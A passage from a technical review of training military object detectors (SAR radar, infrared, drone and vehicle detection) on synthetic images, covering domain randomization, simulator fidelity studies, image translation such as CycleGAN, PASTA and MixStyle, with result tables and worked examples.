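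The combined score, SDQM, looks much better, but its most predictive component is a short training run. This run trains part of YOLO11n for ten passes through the synthetic data and tests the result on labelled real images, which is very close to the outcome SDQM is supposed to predict. The researchers also shuffled the results from all three collections together before dividing them into training and evaluation data, so part of SDQM's correlation could come from separating an easy collection from a hard one. Its rank correlation, which considers only the order of the results, is lower, at 0.68.

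SDQM is still much faster than full training. On one of the datasets, it took about six minutes to compute, while training took more than 11 hours. A developer who has some labelled real images and wants to choose between two synthetic datasets will probably learn more from a short training run than from any distance. Without labelled real images, the distances can show where two datasets differ, but not how much accuracy a detector will lose because of the difference.

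### The SAMPLE experiments with radar images

The most careful comparisons of simulated and real military images use synthetic aperture radar (SAR). ("Synthetic" refers to the antenna, not to simulation.) An antenna on a moving aircraft or satellite sends out microwave pulses and records their echoes, so SAR works at night and through cloud. Software combines many echoes into an image. An echo's delay gives the distance to the reflecting surface, and the frequency shift caused by the antenna's motion gives the surface's position along the flight path. Metal parts reflect strongly, so a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points that changes with the viewing angle. The background has a grainy texture called speckle, caused by interference between echoes.

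The US Air Force Research Laboratory released a dataset called SAMPLE in 2019. It pairs about 1,300 measured radar images of ten types of military vehicle with simulated images of the same vehicles. The measured images come from MSTAR, a public collection over 20 years old.

*The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how its makers matched the simulated images to the measured ones. They corrected the 3D models against photographs from the original measurements, down to the positions of hatches and small equipment, because the radar's wavelength is only about 3 centimetres. They also copied the radar settings and image processing. The simulated ground is still flat and empty, with a statistically rough surface, while the real ground has slopes, rocks and plants. The simulated vehicles have no dents or dirt, and the simulation only approximates how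 the waves scatter.

Because of the remaining differences, an ordinary classifier trained only on simulated images was far less accurate on measured ones. The classifier, DenseNet, named the vehicle type with near-perfect accuracy when all its training images were measured. It only had to name the vehicle in each image, not find it in a larger scene.

The SAMPLE paper also includes a two-dimensional map of features extracted by a network trained on the measured images. For most vehicle types, simulated and measured images formed neighbouring clusters that did not quite overlap. Data that look close on such a map can therefore still produce a large loss of accuracy.

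Part of the loss may come from the background. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes that speckle and ground brightness differ noticeably between simulated and measured images. Scarnati and Lewis (2019), in *A deep learning approach to the Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled*, reduced the speckle, limited the number of brightness levels and transferred background clutter between the two kinds of image. These steps brought the simulated and measured features closer together and helped the classifier when it was trained without measured data.

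Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) also trained only on simulated images. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) reports that Inkawhich's team reached almost 95 percent on measured images by combining several known techniques for making networks generalize. But Camus and colleagues, who develop a competing simulator with the French defence ministry, consider SAMPLE too easy because it shows vehicles only from angles between 10 and 80 degrees, which leaves out direct front, side and rear views, and because few armed forces would have 3D models that match the enemy's vehicles as closely as SAMPLE's models match the vehicles it shows.

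Earlier work supports their criticism. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a harder version of SAMPLE in which the vehicles are not exactly centred and some tanks and infantry fighting vehicles are variants that differ from the 3D models. Camus and colleagues report that accuracy fell from almost 95 to 66 percent in this "slightly less favorable scenario". Most of the 3D models still matched the real vehicles, so the original result depended heavily on the careful pairing. The test also covered only known vehicle types. In *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio added the rest of the public MSTAR images to SAMPLE, partly to let researchers test how classifiers respond to vehicles outside the training classes.

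Camus and colleagues then tried conditions closer to real use. They simulated 21,600 images using one ready-made 3D model per vehicle type, taken from the internet and not adjusted to the test vehicles. During training, they randomly varied the noise, resolution, background and vehicle position. The classifiers reached 86 percent on MSTAR, whose vehicles appear from almost every direction. A previous method trained only on simulated images had reached almost 71 percent.

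The team also examined how radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground, which makes the vehicle look different depending on how rough the soil is. Ignoring this variation in training could lower accuracy by more than 4 percent. The team simulated 30 ground surfaces for every image, producing 648,000 images in less than four hours. Classifiers trained on them reached 87 percent accuracy, only one percentage point above the first result, so most of the remaining errors probably have other causes.

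## Improving the simulator: wider variation or closer physics

A developer can improve synthetic training images by making them more varied or more accurate. Heslinga and colleagues call these aims simulation variation and simulation fidelity. Variation is the number of settings that change from image to image, and how far each one changes. Fidelity is how closely the simulated data match measured data. A plain 3D model with the right surface temperatures may match a thermal image better than a detailed one with the wrong temperatures, so fidelity is not the same as detail. Researchers disagree about which deserves more effort.

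### Domain randomization

Domain randomization means varying a simulator's settings so widely that real conditions may fall inside the range. For a vehicle detector, the procedure could look like this:

1. Draw the scene at random: vehicle, paint, pose, background, light, weather and camera position.
2. Render the image and calculate the boxes from the known positions.
3. Draw the camera's settings at random and apply its effects in the order of the imaging chain: lens blur and flare, motion blur, sensor noise, gain control, then compression. Correct the boxes if an effect moves the object in the frame.
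4. Train the detector on a batch of these images.
5. Repeat with new draws until accuracy stops improving.

Write s for all the settings together, q(s) for the probability of drawing them, and R(s) = (x, y) for the finished image and its labels. Training then looks for the detector h that minimises

average over s drawn from q of ℓ(h(x), y), where (x, y) = R(s)

The developer chooses q. Because the objective is an average over q, rare settings have little effect on it. Suppose 5 percent of the images contain strong glare, and the loss is 1.0 on those and 0.10 on the rest. The average loss is then 0.145. Halving the loss on the glare images would lower the average by 0.025. Reducing the loss on the other images from 0.10 to 0.07 would lower it slightly more, but the detector would still fail in glare.

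Wide ranges also spread the training images thinly. If a simulator has eight independent settings and the developer doubles the range of each, only one image in 2⁸ = 256 has every setting inside the old range, or about 20 in a set of 5,000. The detector can learn from the other images too, but if the old ranges were already right, much of the training covers conditions that will never occur.

The term "domain randomization" comes from robotics. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained a network in simulation to locate objects for a robot, and gave the objects random textures so that the network would not depend on surface appearance. In 2018, Tremblay and colleagues applied the idea to detecting cars, using random shapes and textures and placing cars in unrealistic positions. *Drone Detection using Deep Neural Networks Trained on Pure Synthetic Data* (Wisniewski, Rana and colleagues, 2024) traces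 the practice back to a 2015 paper by Rozantsev and colleagues, which randomized the position, blur, noise and materials of simulated drones before the term was common.

A later variant, structured domain randomization, keeps the scene plausible and varies only things like lighting, layout and camera position. Its inventors found it worked better than using unrealistic scenes. So even supporters of randomization disagree about how much realism to give up.

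### TNO's experiments with military vehicles

Eker, Heslinga and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of simulation variety*, measured how much each kind of variation contributes by removing one at a time. The experiment used four vehicles: the Fennek scout car, the Boxer armoured personnel carrier, the Panzerhaubitze 2000 howitzer and the DAF YA 4440 truck. The baseline set contained 3,200 simulated images. For each comparison, the researchers reduced one setting and left the others alone:

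| Setting | Baseline | Reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Images per vehicle | 800 | 100 |
| Background panoramas | 100 | 4 |
| Textures per 3D model | 3 or 4 | 1 |
| Subtypes per vehicle | up to 7 | 1 |
| Equipment configuration | half standard, half random | standard only |
| Pitch and roll | varied | none |
| Horizontal viewing angles | all | 4 |
| Distances | any from 10 to 100 metres | 3 |

Heslinga and colleagues trained the detector Mask R-CNN on each set, repeated every experiment three times with newly simulated images, and tested on real photographs from the internet. They report that every reduction lowered mAP. The drops cannot be used to rank the settings by importance, because the reductions differ in size. Going from 100 backgrounds to 4 is a much larger cut than going from three textures to one.

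The team then moved to 15 vehicle types. The detector described earlier, with an mAP of about 0.34, was trained on fully varied images. One trained on the same number of images with little variation scored substantially lower, so variation helped. Photographs published online are likely to be sharp and well exposed, so this test is weak evidence of how the detectors would handle noise, glare or rain.

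One result in the four-vehicle experiment hints that fidelity matters. Accuracy varied little between repeats, except when the researchers used a single subtype per vehicle. They think it varied more in that case because some of the 3D models were better than others.

In a follow-up study, *Balancing 3D-model fidelity for training a vehicle detector on simulated data* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2024), the detector classified some of the same 15 vehicle types correctly up to 85 percent of the time and never recognised others. Accuracy rose with the number of polygons, the flat faces that make up a 3D model. The T-90 tank model had 12,261 polygons, while the M109 howitzer model had only 625.

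The researchers tried to even out these differences by simplifying the models to about 1,000 polygons. They removed antennas and small mirrors, then rebuilt each surface on a coarser grid. On the T-90, the smoke grenade launchers turned into a textured block. They generated 6,000 images for each version and trained two detectors six times on each:

| 3D models | mAP, Grounding DINO | mAP, Mask R-CNN |
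|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.351 | 0.349 |
| All simplified, lightly | 0.308 | 0.318 |
| All simplified, heavily | 0.296 | 0.296 |
| Only detailed models simplified, lightly | 0.322 | 0.313 |
| Only detailed models simplified, heavily | 0.310 | 0.286 |

Simplifying the models lowered accuracy in every case. The results are more convincing for Mask R-CNN, whose scores varied by about 0.01 between runs, than for Grounding DINO, whose scores varied by about 0.03, as much as its smallest drop.

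When Eker and colleagues lightly simplified only the detailed 3D models, the detector got better at recognising several vehicles whose crude models had not changed. This suggests that it had been using the level of detail as a shortcut to identify vehicles. A detector that sees fine detail mostly on simulated T-90s may call any finely detailed real vehicle a T-90. The researchers recommend improving the crude models instead of simplifying the good ones, and say that texture quality or accurate shape may matter more than the number of polygons. The paper does not describe its test images, so its scores are hard to compare with those of other studies.

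TNO's work shows that losing either variation or detail harms performance. It cannot show which matters more, because 96 fewer backgrounds and 11,000 fewer polygons cannot be compared on a common scale. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) also cites several studies in which both affected performance. Heslinga and colleagues support the claim that high-fidelity simulators do no better than simple ones with research from education, where simulators train people, so it is weaker evidence about simulators that train vision models.

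### Drone detectors trained only on synthetic images

The best evidence that rendered images can be enough comes from detecting small drones with visible-light cameras. Wisniewski and colleagues used Blender to render five models of drone in front of panoramic photographs, with random camera positions and focal lengths. They trained the detector Faster R-CNN on 5,000 of these images, without any real pictures of drones, and averaged the results of eight training runs. For comparison, they used published scores of the same type of detector trained on real images from each test collection:

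| Test collection | AP@50, synthetic | AP@50, real | AP@50:95, synthetic | AP@50:95, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAV-VID | 0.970 | 0.978 | 0.526 | 0.592 |
| Drone-vs-Bird | 0.498 | 0.632 | 0.187 | 0.283 |
| Anti-UAV | 0.678 | 0.977 | 0.299 | 0.581 |

On MAV-VID, which the team considers the easiest collection, the detector trained on synthetic images found drones almost as well as the one trained on real images, though its boxes fitted less well. On the other two collections, the gap was large. This comparison favours the real images, because each detector trained on them was tested on the same collection. A fairer comparison is with a detector that another group trained on real images from Drone-vs-Bird and tested on Anti-UAV. It scored 0.542, lower than the 0.678 from synthetic images, although the two tests may have used different parts of Anti-UAV. A large part of the loss on Anti-UAV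 therefore seems to come from how unusual that collection is, and not from simulation alone.

The team also tested whether less realistic scenes would help. They added random cubes and cones, scattered street furniture through the air, or replaced the backgrounds with coloured patterns. None of these changes significantly improved on plain, realistic scenes. Adding simulated birds, which the team had designed for the Drone-vs-Bird dataset, lowered AP@50 on that dataset from 0.497 to 0.403.

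Widening the range of camera positions helped only up to a point. Scores were similar with bounds of 20, 40 or 80 metres. With bounds of 160 metres, which make more drones appear small, AP@50 fell to 0.880 on MAV-VID but reached 0.536 on Drone-vs-Bird, where drones often appear small. At 320 metres, AP@50 fell sharply on all three collections. The best range therefore depends on how large drones will appear in the real images.

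In *SynDroneVision*, Lenhard, Weinmann and colleagues (2024) used a more elaborate simulator, rendering about 131,000 training images in Unreal Engine 5 with 13 drone models, eight environments and realistic changes in sunlight. Four detectors trained only on these images scored 0.639 to 0.733 mAP@50 on DUT Anti-UAV, a collection of real photographs. The same detectors scored 0.896 to 0.935 after training on real images from that collection. The best model trained only on synthetic images still missed about 40 percent of the drones.

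On UAV-Eagle, which neither kind of training had used, the scores were almost equal, at 0.810 for synthetic training images and 0.819 for real ones. On a third collection, real images again scored higher, by 0.569 to 0.474. UAV-Eagle has only 510 images of a single drone model, so the near-equal scores there are encouraging but not strong evidence. The older *Driving in the Matrix* (2016) shows the same pattern for cars. A detector trained on many simulated images beat one trained on real street scenes from a different dataset than the test images.

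Adding more kinds of variation does not guarantee transfer either. For *SimD3*, Pandat, Muvva and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 drone models, some carrying parcels or other loads, along with fog, snow and eight kinds of birds. Even after they added real images from DUT Anti-UAV to the training data, mAP@50 was only 0.19 to 0.38 on two other real collections. The study did not compare training sets with and without birds and weather, so it does not show whether these helped.

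Together, the drone studies support a moderate case for variation. Rendered images can replace real ones when the test conditions are simple and the simulator covers them. Unrealistic scenes have not proved better than realistic ones.

### Infrared, radar and sonar

The case for closer physics is strongest for sensors that do not record visible light. Brightness in a thermal image depends on temperature and emissivity (see the section on thermal cameras), so randomising colours does not vary the image in physically possible ways. The single-photon camera experiments showed that the physics of the sensor can matter too.

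In *Deep Learning for Automatic Target Recognition*, Westlake, Volonakis and colleagues (2020) tried to detect ships in long-wave infrared without any real infrared training images. They combined physics with domain randomization to make 972,000 synthetic images of ten ship classes. Their commercial military simulator used an atmospheric model to calculate the loss of radiation in the air, but they drew the ships' surface temperatures at random rather than calculating them from weather and engine use. They made the exhaust funnels about 40 degrees warmer and gave each ship nine different heat patterns.

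During training, the team also pasted in skies, waves and coastlines from greyscale photographs and added blur and fixed-pattern noise. They compared three training sets by their F-score:

| Training images | Best F-score on real infrared video |
|---|---|
| Synthetic infrared only | 0.42 |
| Plus 8,343 visible-light photographs of ships | 0.50 |
| Plus the same photographs, converted to imitate infrared | 0.96 |

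The program converted each photograph crudely, by applying random linear changes to its brightness, which cannot reveal which parts of a ship are warm. The photographs also had no bounding boxes, only the name of the ship from the web search that found them. They still more than doubled the score, and the best model reached 99 percent precision and 93 percent recall.

This result fits neither side of the dispute well. Varying the chosen settings did not close the gap, even across almost a million images with random heat patterns. The remedy was real photographs rather than better physics, with shapes and textures that the simulator lacked, in a wide range of grey levels.

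The result is also narrow. The test used one video of one frigate, and the scoring ignored whether the detector identified the ship correctly. The figures are the highest each model reached on that video during training, and someone choosing a model without the video could not be sure of picking the best one.

For radar, the simulator has to calculate where strong echoes come from, because a classifier can't learn a vehicle's shape from echoes placed at random. The program in *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* searches a 3D model for places where two or three surfaces form a corner, because these reflect waves straight back. Each surface has a material with its own reflectivity, roughness and electrical properties. The researchers also match the resolution, sampling and noise of the real radar.

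Even so, variation matters in radar too. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, a classifier trained only on simulated images reached 75 percent accuracy on real ones, compared with 95 percent for one trained on real images of exactly the same vehicles. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained the second classifier on real images of only one variant each of the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and the T-72 tank, then tested it on other variants. The classifier trained on simulated images, which were less realistic but more varied, did better by 12.5 percent for the BMP-2 and 5.6 percent for the T-72.

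The later work by Camus and colleagues also combined calculated echoes with random variation. Their figure for the accuracy lost by ignoring reflections off the soil is one of the few direct measurements of how much modeling a particular radar effect helps.

A sonar experiment by Heslinga and colleagues suggests that simulating the conditions a classifier will face can help more than simulating a wider set of unrelated ones. They simulated echoes from hollow steel spheres, which stood for targets, and granite spheres, which stood for clutter, in four kinds of sea. Classifiers trained only on the other seas consistently did worst in the sea used for testing. Adding simulated echoes from the test sea improved all three types of classifier the team tried. All the data were simulated, so the experiment did not measure the gap to real sonar. *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare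 Classes* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for wildlife cameras. Adding night images of simulated deer helped more than varying pose, lighting or the animal model, since about half the real pictures were taken at night. The paper suggests matching the real ratio of day to night.

Advocates of wider variation and advocates of closer physics are partly arguing about different things. Physics determines which images are possible, and variation determines how many of those images are used to train the detector. A developer who can calculate or measure an effect has good reason to do so, and can randomize the quantities that remain unknown, such as how long ago a truck's engine was running.

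### Fitting a simulator to recordings

A developer can also measure the simulator's errors and add them to the simulation. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example, a racing drone from the University of Zurich called Swift. Swift learned to fly by trial and error in simulation, using an estimate of its position and speed that software derived from a camera and inertial sensors.

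In the real world, that estimate drifts and the aircraft does not respond exactly as the simulator predicts. The team therefore flew the drone on a real track while a motion-capture system recorded its true position. They compared the recordings with the drone's own estimates and with the simulator's predictions, which gave two sets of errors:

- perception error = estimated state − true state
- dynamics error = measured acceleration − simulated acceleration

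The team modeled the perception errors with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that could generate new, similar errors. A simpler method predicted the dynamics error from the most similar moments in the recorded flights. The team added both errors to the simulator and continued training there. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

The control network never received raw images, so the simulator had to reproduce the errors in only a few numbers rather than the appearance of every pixel, which is far easier than correcting a simulator for an object detector. The learned errors also apply only to similar conditions, and the team acknowledged that Swift could fail if its surroundings looked different from those in training, for example because the lighting had changed.

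The same principle works for images when developers can isolate one effect, as Amorim and Proença did with recorded video noise and Perez and colleagues did with their measured sensor model.

Other researchers rebuild the scene from real footage. Gaussian splatting, a popular method, represents a place as millions of soft, coloured blobs. Software adjusts their positions, sizes and colours until the rendered views match the recorded frames, and can then render the place from new viewpoints. *Vid2Sim* (Xie and colleagues, 2025) used this method to turn ordinary video of city streets into training environments for robots. Robots trained in these environments navigated real streets more successfully than robots trained in earlier simulators.

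Reconstruction copies textures and clutter that an artist would leave out, but it also preserves the conditions at the time of recording. Shadows stay where they were, and a reconstruction from thermal video would keep the temperatures of that hour. Combining many frames tends to average out sensor noise, so developers would have to add the camera's effects afterwards. The robot navigation results may also not carry over to telling military vehicles apart, which is a different task.

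### Choosing changes with explanation maps

When a detector confuses two vehicles, its developers can look for the part of the image that misleads it. Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) used a method called SHAP to do this in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*. SHAP hides random areas of an image 1,000 times and calculates how much each area contributes on average to the score for a class. This produces a map of the areas the detector relies on.

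The team, from the Alan Turing Institute and the US Army's research laboratory, used real mid-wave infrared images of eight vehicle types, taken at night. They trained a small detector on 9,000 front and rear views and tested it on side views, where its mAP@50 was 0.900. Adding 9,000 synthetic images that included side views raised this to 0.946. The detector still mistook some vehicles for the BTR-70, an armoured personnel carrier, and the maps suggested two changes.

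The detector confused an SUV with the BTR-70 in 57 cases. The maps showed that it relied on the SUV's hot bonnet, which resembled the BTR-70's exhaust, and neglected the side and rear, where the synthetic SUV had shiny reflections that the real one lacked. After the team made the synthetic SUV's surface less smooth, and so more realistic, the confusions fell to 24 and mAP@50 rose to 0.957.

The ZSU-23, an anti-aircraft vehicle, has a hot engine panel that also resembles the BTR-70's exhaust. The team made the synthetic panel much darker than the real one, and this less realistic version also raised mAP@50 to 0.957. With both changes, it reached 0.961.

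In the paper's simple model, a feature's weight is proportional to its average strength in one class minus its average strength in the other. This explains the SUV result but not the ZSU-23 result. Suppose a hot spot has an average strength of 0.9 in both vehicles, so its weight is zero. If dark synthetic panels lower the ZSU-23's average to 0.5, the hot spot becomes evidence for the BTR-70, with a weight of 0.4. The network should then mistake a real ZSU-23 with a hot engine for a BTR-70 more often, but it did so less often. Perhaps the network had to learn to recognise the ZSU-23 by its other parts because of the dark panels, which a model based on averages cannot represent.

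The experiment shows that neither more nor less realism is always right, but the gain from the two changes was only 0.015. The team also calculated the maps on test images, so the changes may suit those images better than new ones. Every training set included real images, and an expert had to edit each 3D model by hand.

### Effects that nobody modelled

All these methods improve effects that the simulator already contains or that its developers have noticed. An effect the developers overlook can still make a model perform poorly on real images. The videos in the Anti-UAV collection, for example, come from a security camera that prints Chinese characters, numbers and crosshairs on the picture. Wisniewski and colleagues had varied the viewpoint, background, noise and compression, but their simulator never drew text on an image. They believe that these overlays and night scenes in which only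 a drone's lights are visible explain most of the poor result.

Widening the existing ranges would not have helped, because no combination of camera angles and backgrounds produces a crosshair, so p_sim is zero for images with one, whatever q the developer chooses. Adding noise to the training images helped a little. It raised AP@50 on Anti-UAV from 0.630 to 0.667, still far below the 0.977 of the detector trained on Anti-UAV itself.

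Real training images can have the same omission. The detector that scored 0.542 on Anti-UAV was trained on real footage without overlays. Its developers blamed the low score on overlays and other image artefacts, changed their image augmentation to reduce false alarms, and raised the score to 0.787. They could correct this only because they had real footage that showed the problem.

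## Aligning synthetic and real images during training and use

Unlabelled real footage is much easier to collect than labelled footage. Domain adaptation uses such footage to fit a detector to the conditions in which it will work. Domain generalization prepares a detector for conditions of which the developer has no images at all. The methods differ in what they change:

| What changes | Method | Real images needed |
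|---|---|---|
| Training pixels | Image translation | Unlabelled images from the target camera, or matched pairs from two cameras |
| Training pixels | PASTA | None |
| Features inside the network | MixStyle | None, but the training images must vary in style |
| Features inside the network | Adversarial alignment | Unlabelled images from the target conditions |
| Labels | Self-training | Unlabelled images from the target conditions |
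| The model or its input, in use | Test-time adaptation | Images that arrive during use |

### Translating synthetic images

An image-translation network turns a synthetic image into one that resembles the output of a real camera. The developer then trains the detector on the translated images with the original boxes. Since matching synthetic and real pictures of the same scene rarely exist, the network usually has to learn from two unmatched collections. The best-known method for this is CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. It trains two translators, G from synthetic to real and F from real to synthetic. It also trains a discriminator for each direction, a network that estimates how likely it is that an image is genuine and not a translation. For a synthetic image x, a real image r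 and the discriminator D of real images, the adversarial loss is

average of log D(r) + average of log(1 − D(G(x)))

Training adjusts D to raise this value and G to lower it, so the translations become harder to tell from real images. A matching loss applies to F. But this loss would be just as low if G turned a picture of a tank into a realistic empty field. CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle-consistency loss, which compares each image with the result of translating it there and back:

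average of |F(G(x)) − x| + average of |G(F(r)) − r|

The bars stand for the total difference between pixels. The full objective is the sum of the two adversarial losses and ten times the cycle-consistency loss.

The main risk of image translation is that it changes the image so that the label no longer matches, and a low cycle loss doesn't rule this out. Suppose G moves every vehicle 7 pixels to the right and F moves it back. The cycle loss is zero, but for a vehicle 20 pixels wide, the original box now has an IoU of only 13/27 ≈ 0.48 with the correct one.

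G can even hide details that F can still restore. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) translated aerial photographs into maps and back. Black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstructed photograph, although the map showed the roof as plain grey. The map encoded the missing details in a faint high-frequency pattern. Noise of about three grey levels out of 256 was enough to spoil the reconstruction.

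Translation is most likely to add or remove objects when they are more common in one image collection than in the other. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed this with brain scans in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. Half of their source images contained tumours. A CycleGAN whose target images were all healthy removed tumours, and one whose target images all contained tumours added them. They warn about translated scans that doctors interpret, and do not object to using translated images as training data. However, the same error can make labels carried over from simulated images wrong. If a developer's unlabelled field footage shows mostly empty terrain, the translator may erase simulated vehicles whose labels remain, and the detector would then learn to identify empty ground as a truck.

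*Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement* (2021) explains how the discriminator can cause both good and bad changes. If only the real images contain sensor noise, the discriminator will use noise to recognise them, and the generator will learn to add it. But the discriminator will also use differences in content. Images from Grand Theft Auto V have more sky at the top than the real street photographs in the Cityscapes dataset, which often have trees there, so several translation models added trees to the sky. To prevent this, the paper shows the discriminator small patches, about 7 percent of the image, and matches synthetic and real patches with similar content.

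Other researchers limit what the translator may alter. *Component-Aware Structure-Preserving Style Transfer for Satellite Visual Sim2Real Data Construction* (2026) changes only the satellite and treats solar panels, antennas and other components separately. *FD-DB* (2026) likewise argues that suppressing deformation matters as much as realism. The RetinaGAN method requires an object detector to give consistent results before and after translation, but according to *Sim2real Image Translation Enables Viewpoint-Robust Policies from Fixed-Camera Datasets* (2026), training that detector takes thousands of labelled images. A developer who had those images would have less need for translation.

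Translating a simulated image into a realistic one can change an object even when its bounding box remains correct. *BodyBridge* (Azer and Flohr, 2026) translated simulated street video with a diffusion model and compared the pedestrians' joints with their positions in the simulator. When only scene depth guided the model, 67 percent of the joints of nearby pedestrians were in roughly the right place, and some people faced the wrong way. Additional guidance about the body raised this to 81 percent. The researchers then added about 900 translated frames to a detector's training set and measured pedestrian detection on KITTI, a real driving dataset. The most accurate translations made almost no difference, and the less accurate ones lowered AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 by 0.010 to 0.039.

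### From colour photographs to infrared

*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test for military thermal cameras. The TNO team translated real colour photographs, not renders, so the study measures the translation from visible light to infrared without simulator errors.

The researchers used five drone datasets with matching colour and long-wave infrared images. Three supplied training pairs for the translators, though 95 percent of the 24,704 pairs came from DroneVehicle. The other two represented new conditions. Kust4K looks similar to the training datasets, while vehicles in VTUAV appear much larger because its drones flew at only 5 to 20 metres.

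For each of the two new datasets, the team translated the colour training images into infrared, kept their bounding boxes, and added the translated images to the real infrared images from the first three datasets. They trained the detector RF-DETR on this mixture and tested it on real infrared images from the new dataset. None of the translation models had been trained on infrared images from either new dataset.

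The comparison included pix2pixHD, which learns from matched pairs, and two versions of ControlNet, which makes a diffusion model follow the layout of an input image. One version used the image generator Stable Diffusion (SD) and the other used FLUX. The fourth translator, FLUX-LoRA, was an image-editing model that the team fine-tuned to turn drone photographs into thermal images on instruction. The table gives mAP@50:95, averaged over three training runs:

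| Images added from the new dataset | Kust4K | VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.256 |
| Colour photographs | 0.571 | 0.301 |
| The same photographs in greyscale | 0.593 | 0.337 |
| pix2pixHD | 0.563 | 0.320 |
| FLUX-LoRA | 0.463 | 0.211 |
| FLUX-ControlNet | 0.548 | 0.386 |
| SD-ControlNet | 0.600 | 0.373 |
| SD-ControlNet, three infrared styles | 0.593 | 0.406 |
| Greyscale and SD-ControlNet | 0.624 | 0.402 |
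| Real infrared | 0.675 | 0.523 |

Greyscale photographs contain no temperature information, yet they produced about half the gain that real infrared did on Kust4K and 30 percent of it on VTUAV. This part of the gain must come from the content of the new scenes, such as viewpoints, backgrounds and vehicle sizes. On Kust4K, the best single translator beat greyscale by only 0.007, which is no more than greyscale's variation between runs. Translation helped more on VTUAV, especially when the researchers produced each image in the styles of all three training datasets. Researchers who evaluate a translator without a greyscale baseline could credit it with gains it did not cause.

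Using FLUX-LoRA gave worse results than adding nothing. Eker and colleagues found that it sometimes moved the vehicles without moving their bounding boxes, and they consider this the main reason for its poor scores.

The method requires labelled colour photographs from the new conditions, which an army may not have. The team also discarded image pairs that software could not align, most often because the colour image was too dark, so night scenes, where thermal cameras are most useful, are probably underrepresented.

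### PASTA: varying fine detail

Chattopadhyay, Sarangmath and colleagues (2022) developed *PASTA* to make up for the limited variety of fine texture in synthetic images. The method needs no real images. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves form broad areas of light and shade, while high-frequency waves form edges, texture and noise. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets the position of its crests. The phase largely determines where the waves add up to form an edge, so changing it would move or break up objects and invalidate their boxes. PASTA therefore changes the amplitude:

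1. Compute the amplitude and phase of every wave in each colour channel.
2. For each pair of vertical and horizontal frequencies (m, n), draw a random factor from a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ(m, n).
3. Multiply the amplitude by this factor.
4. Combine the new amplitudes with the old phases and transform the result back into an image.

The standard deviation grows with frequency:

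σ(m, n) = (2α × √((m² + n²) / (H² + W²)))^k + β

H and W are the image's height and width in pixels. With the paper's settings (α = 3, k = 2, β = 0.25), σ is 0.25 at the lowest frequency, 2.5 halfway up the range and 9.25 at the top.

At a σ of 9.25, nearly half of the random factors are negative. A negative amplitude turns crests into troughs, which shifts the phase by half a wave. Read literally, the formula preserves the phase of broad structures but scrambles the finest detail. This is probably harmless for a car that fills much of a street scene, but a vehicle that covers a few pixels consists mostly of fine detail, so PASTA could damage its appearance. A developer working with drone images should therefore test milder settings.

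Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained the detector Faster R-CNN to find cars in Sim10K, about 10,000 images from Grand Theft Auto V, and tested it on Cityscapes. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are a smaller and a larger version of the network that extracts the features. RandAugment applies random standard changes, in this case to colour, contrast and similar properties:

| Training | mAP@50, ResNet-50 | mAP@50, ResNet-101 |
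|---|---|---|
| Sim10K only | 0.394 | 0.433 |
| With random brightness, contrast and colour | 0.515 | 0.522 |
| With RandAugment | 0.528 | 0.572 |
| With PASTA | 0.563 | 0.552 |
| With RandAugment and PASTA | 0.583 | 0.599 |
| Best adaptation method, using unlabelled real images | – | 0.532 |
| Labelled real images | – | 0.704 |

Random changes to brightness, contrast and colour brought most of the improvement that PASTA did, so strong variation of any kind provides much of the benefit. Changing high frequencies more, instead of treating all frequencies alike, added 0.034. PASTA also beat the adaptation methods, even though they learned from real images. The paper took their scores from earlier publications, so differences in training may explain part of the lead. Still, a developer should try these simple changes before building a translator.

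### MixStyle: mixing feature statistics

Inside a convolutional network, each channel is a map of how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. In the early layers, the mean and standard deviation of a channel depend largely on the style of the image, such as its contrast and colours. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, create new styles during training by mixing these two numbers between images:

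1. Pair each training image with another, preferably from a different source.
2. In each channel, subtract the image's own mean μ₁ and divide by its own standard deviation σ₁.
3. Draw a random weight w between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply by wσ₁ + (1 − w)σ₂ and add wμ₁ + (1 − w)μ₂, where μ₂ and σ₂ belong to the other image.

The labels stay the same. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in a synthetic image, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3 in its partner. With w = 0.5, the mixed mean is 3 and the mixed standard deviation is 2. A position with the value 4 becomes 7, which is still two standard deviations above the mean. The pattern stays the same but its contrast changes, much as it would under a different gain setting. Because MixStyle only shifts and rescales each channel, it cannot add effects that neither image contains, such as fixed-pattern noise or a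 scratch on the lens.

The method reduces accuracy if developers apply it too late in the network, where the statistics describe the object as well as the style. In a test with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, mixing after the first three of four blocks of layers raised average accuracy on unseen styles from 79.5 to 82.8 percent, while mixing after all four lowered it to 75.6 percent.

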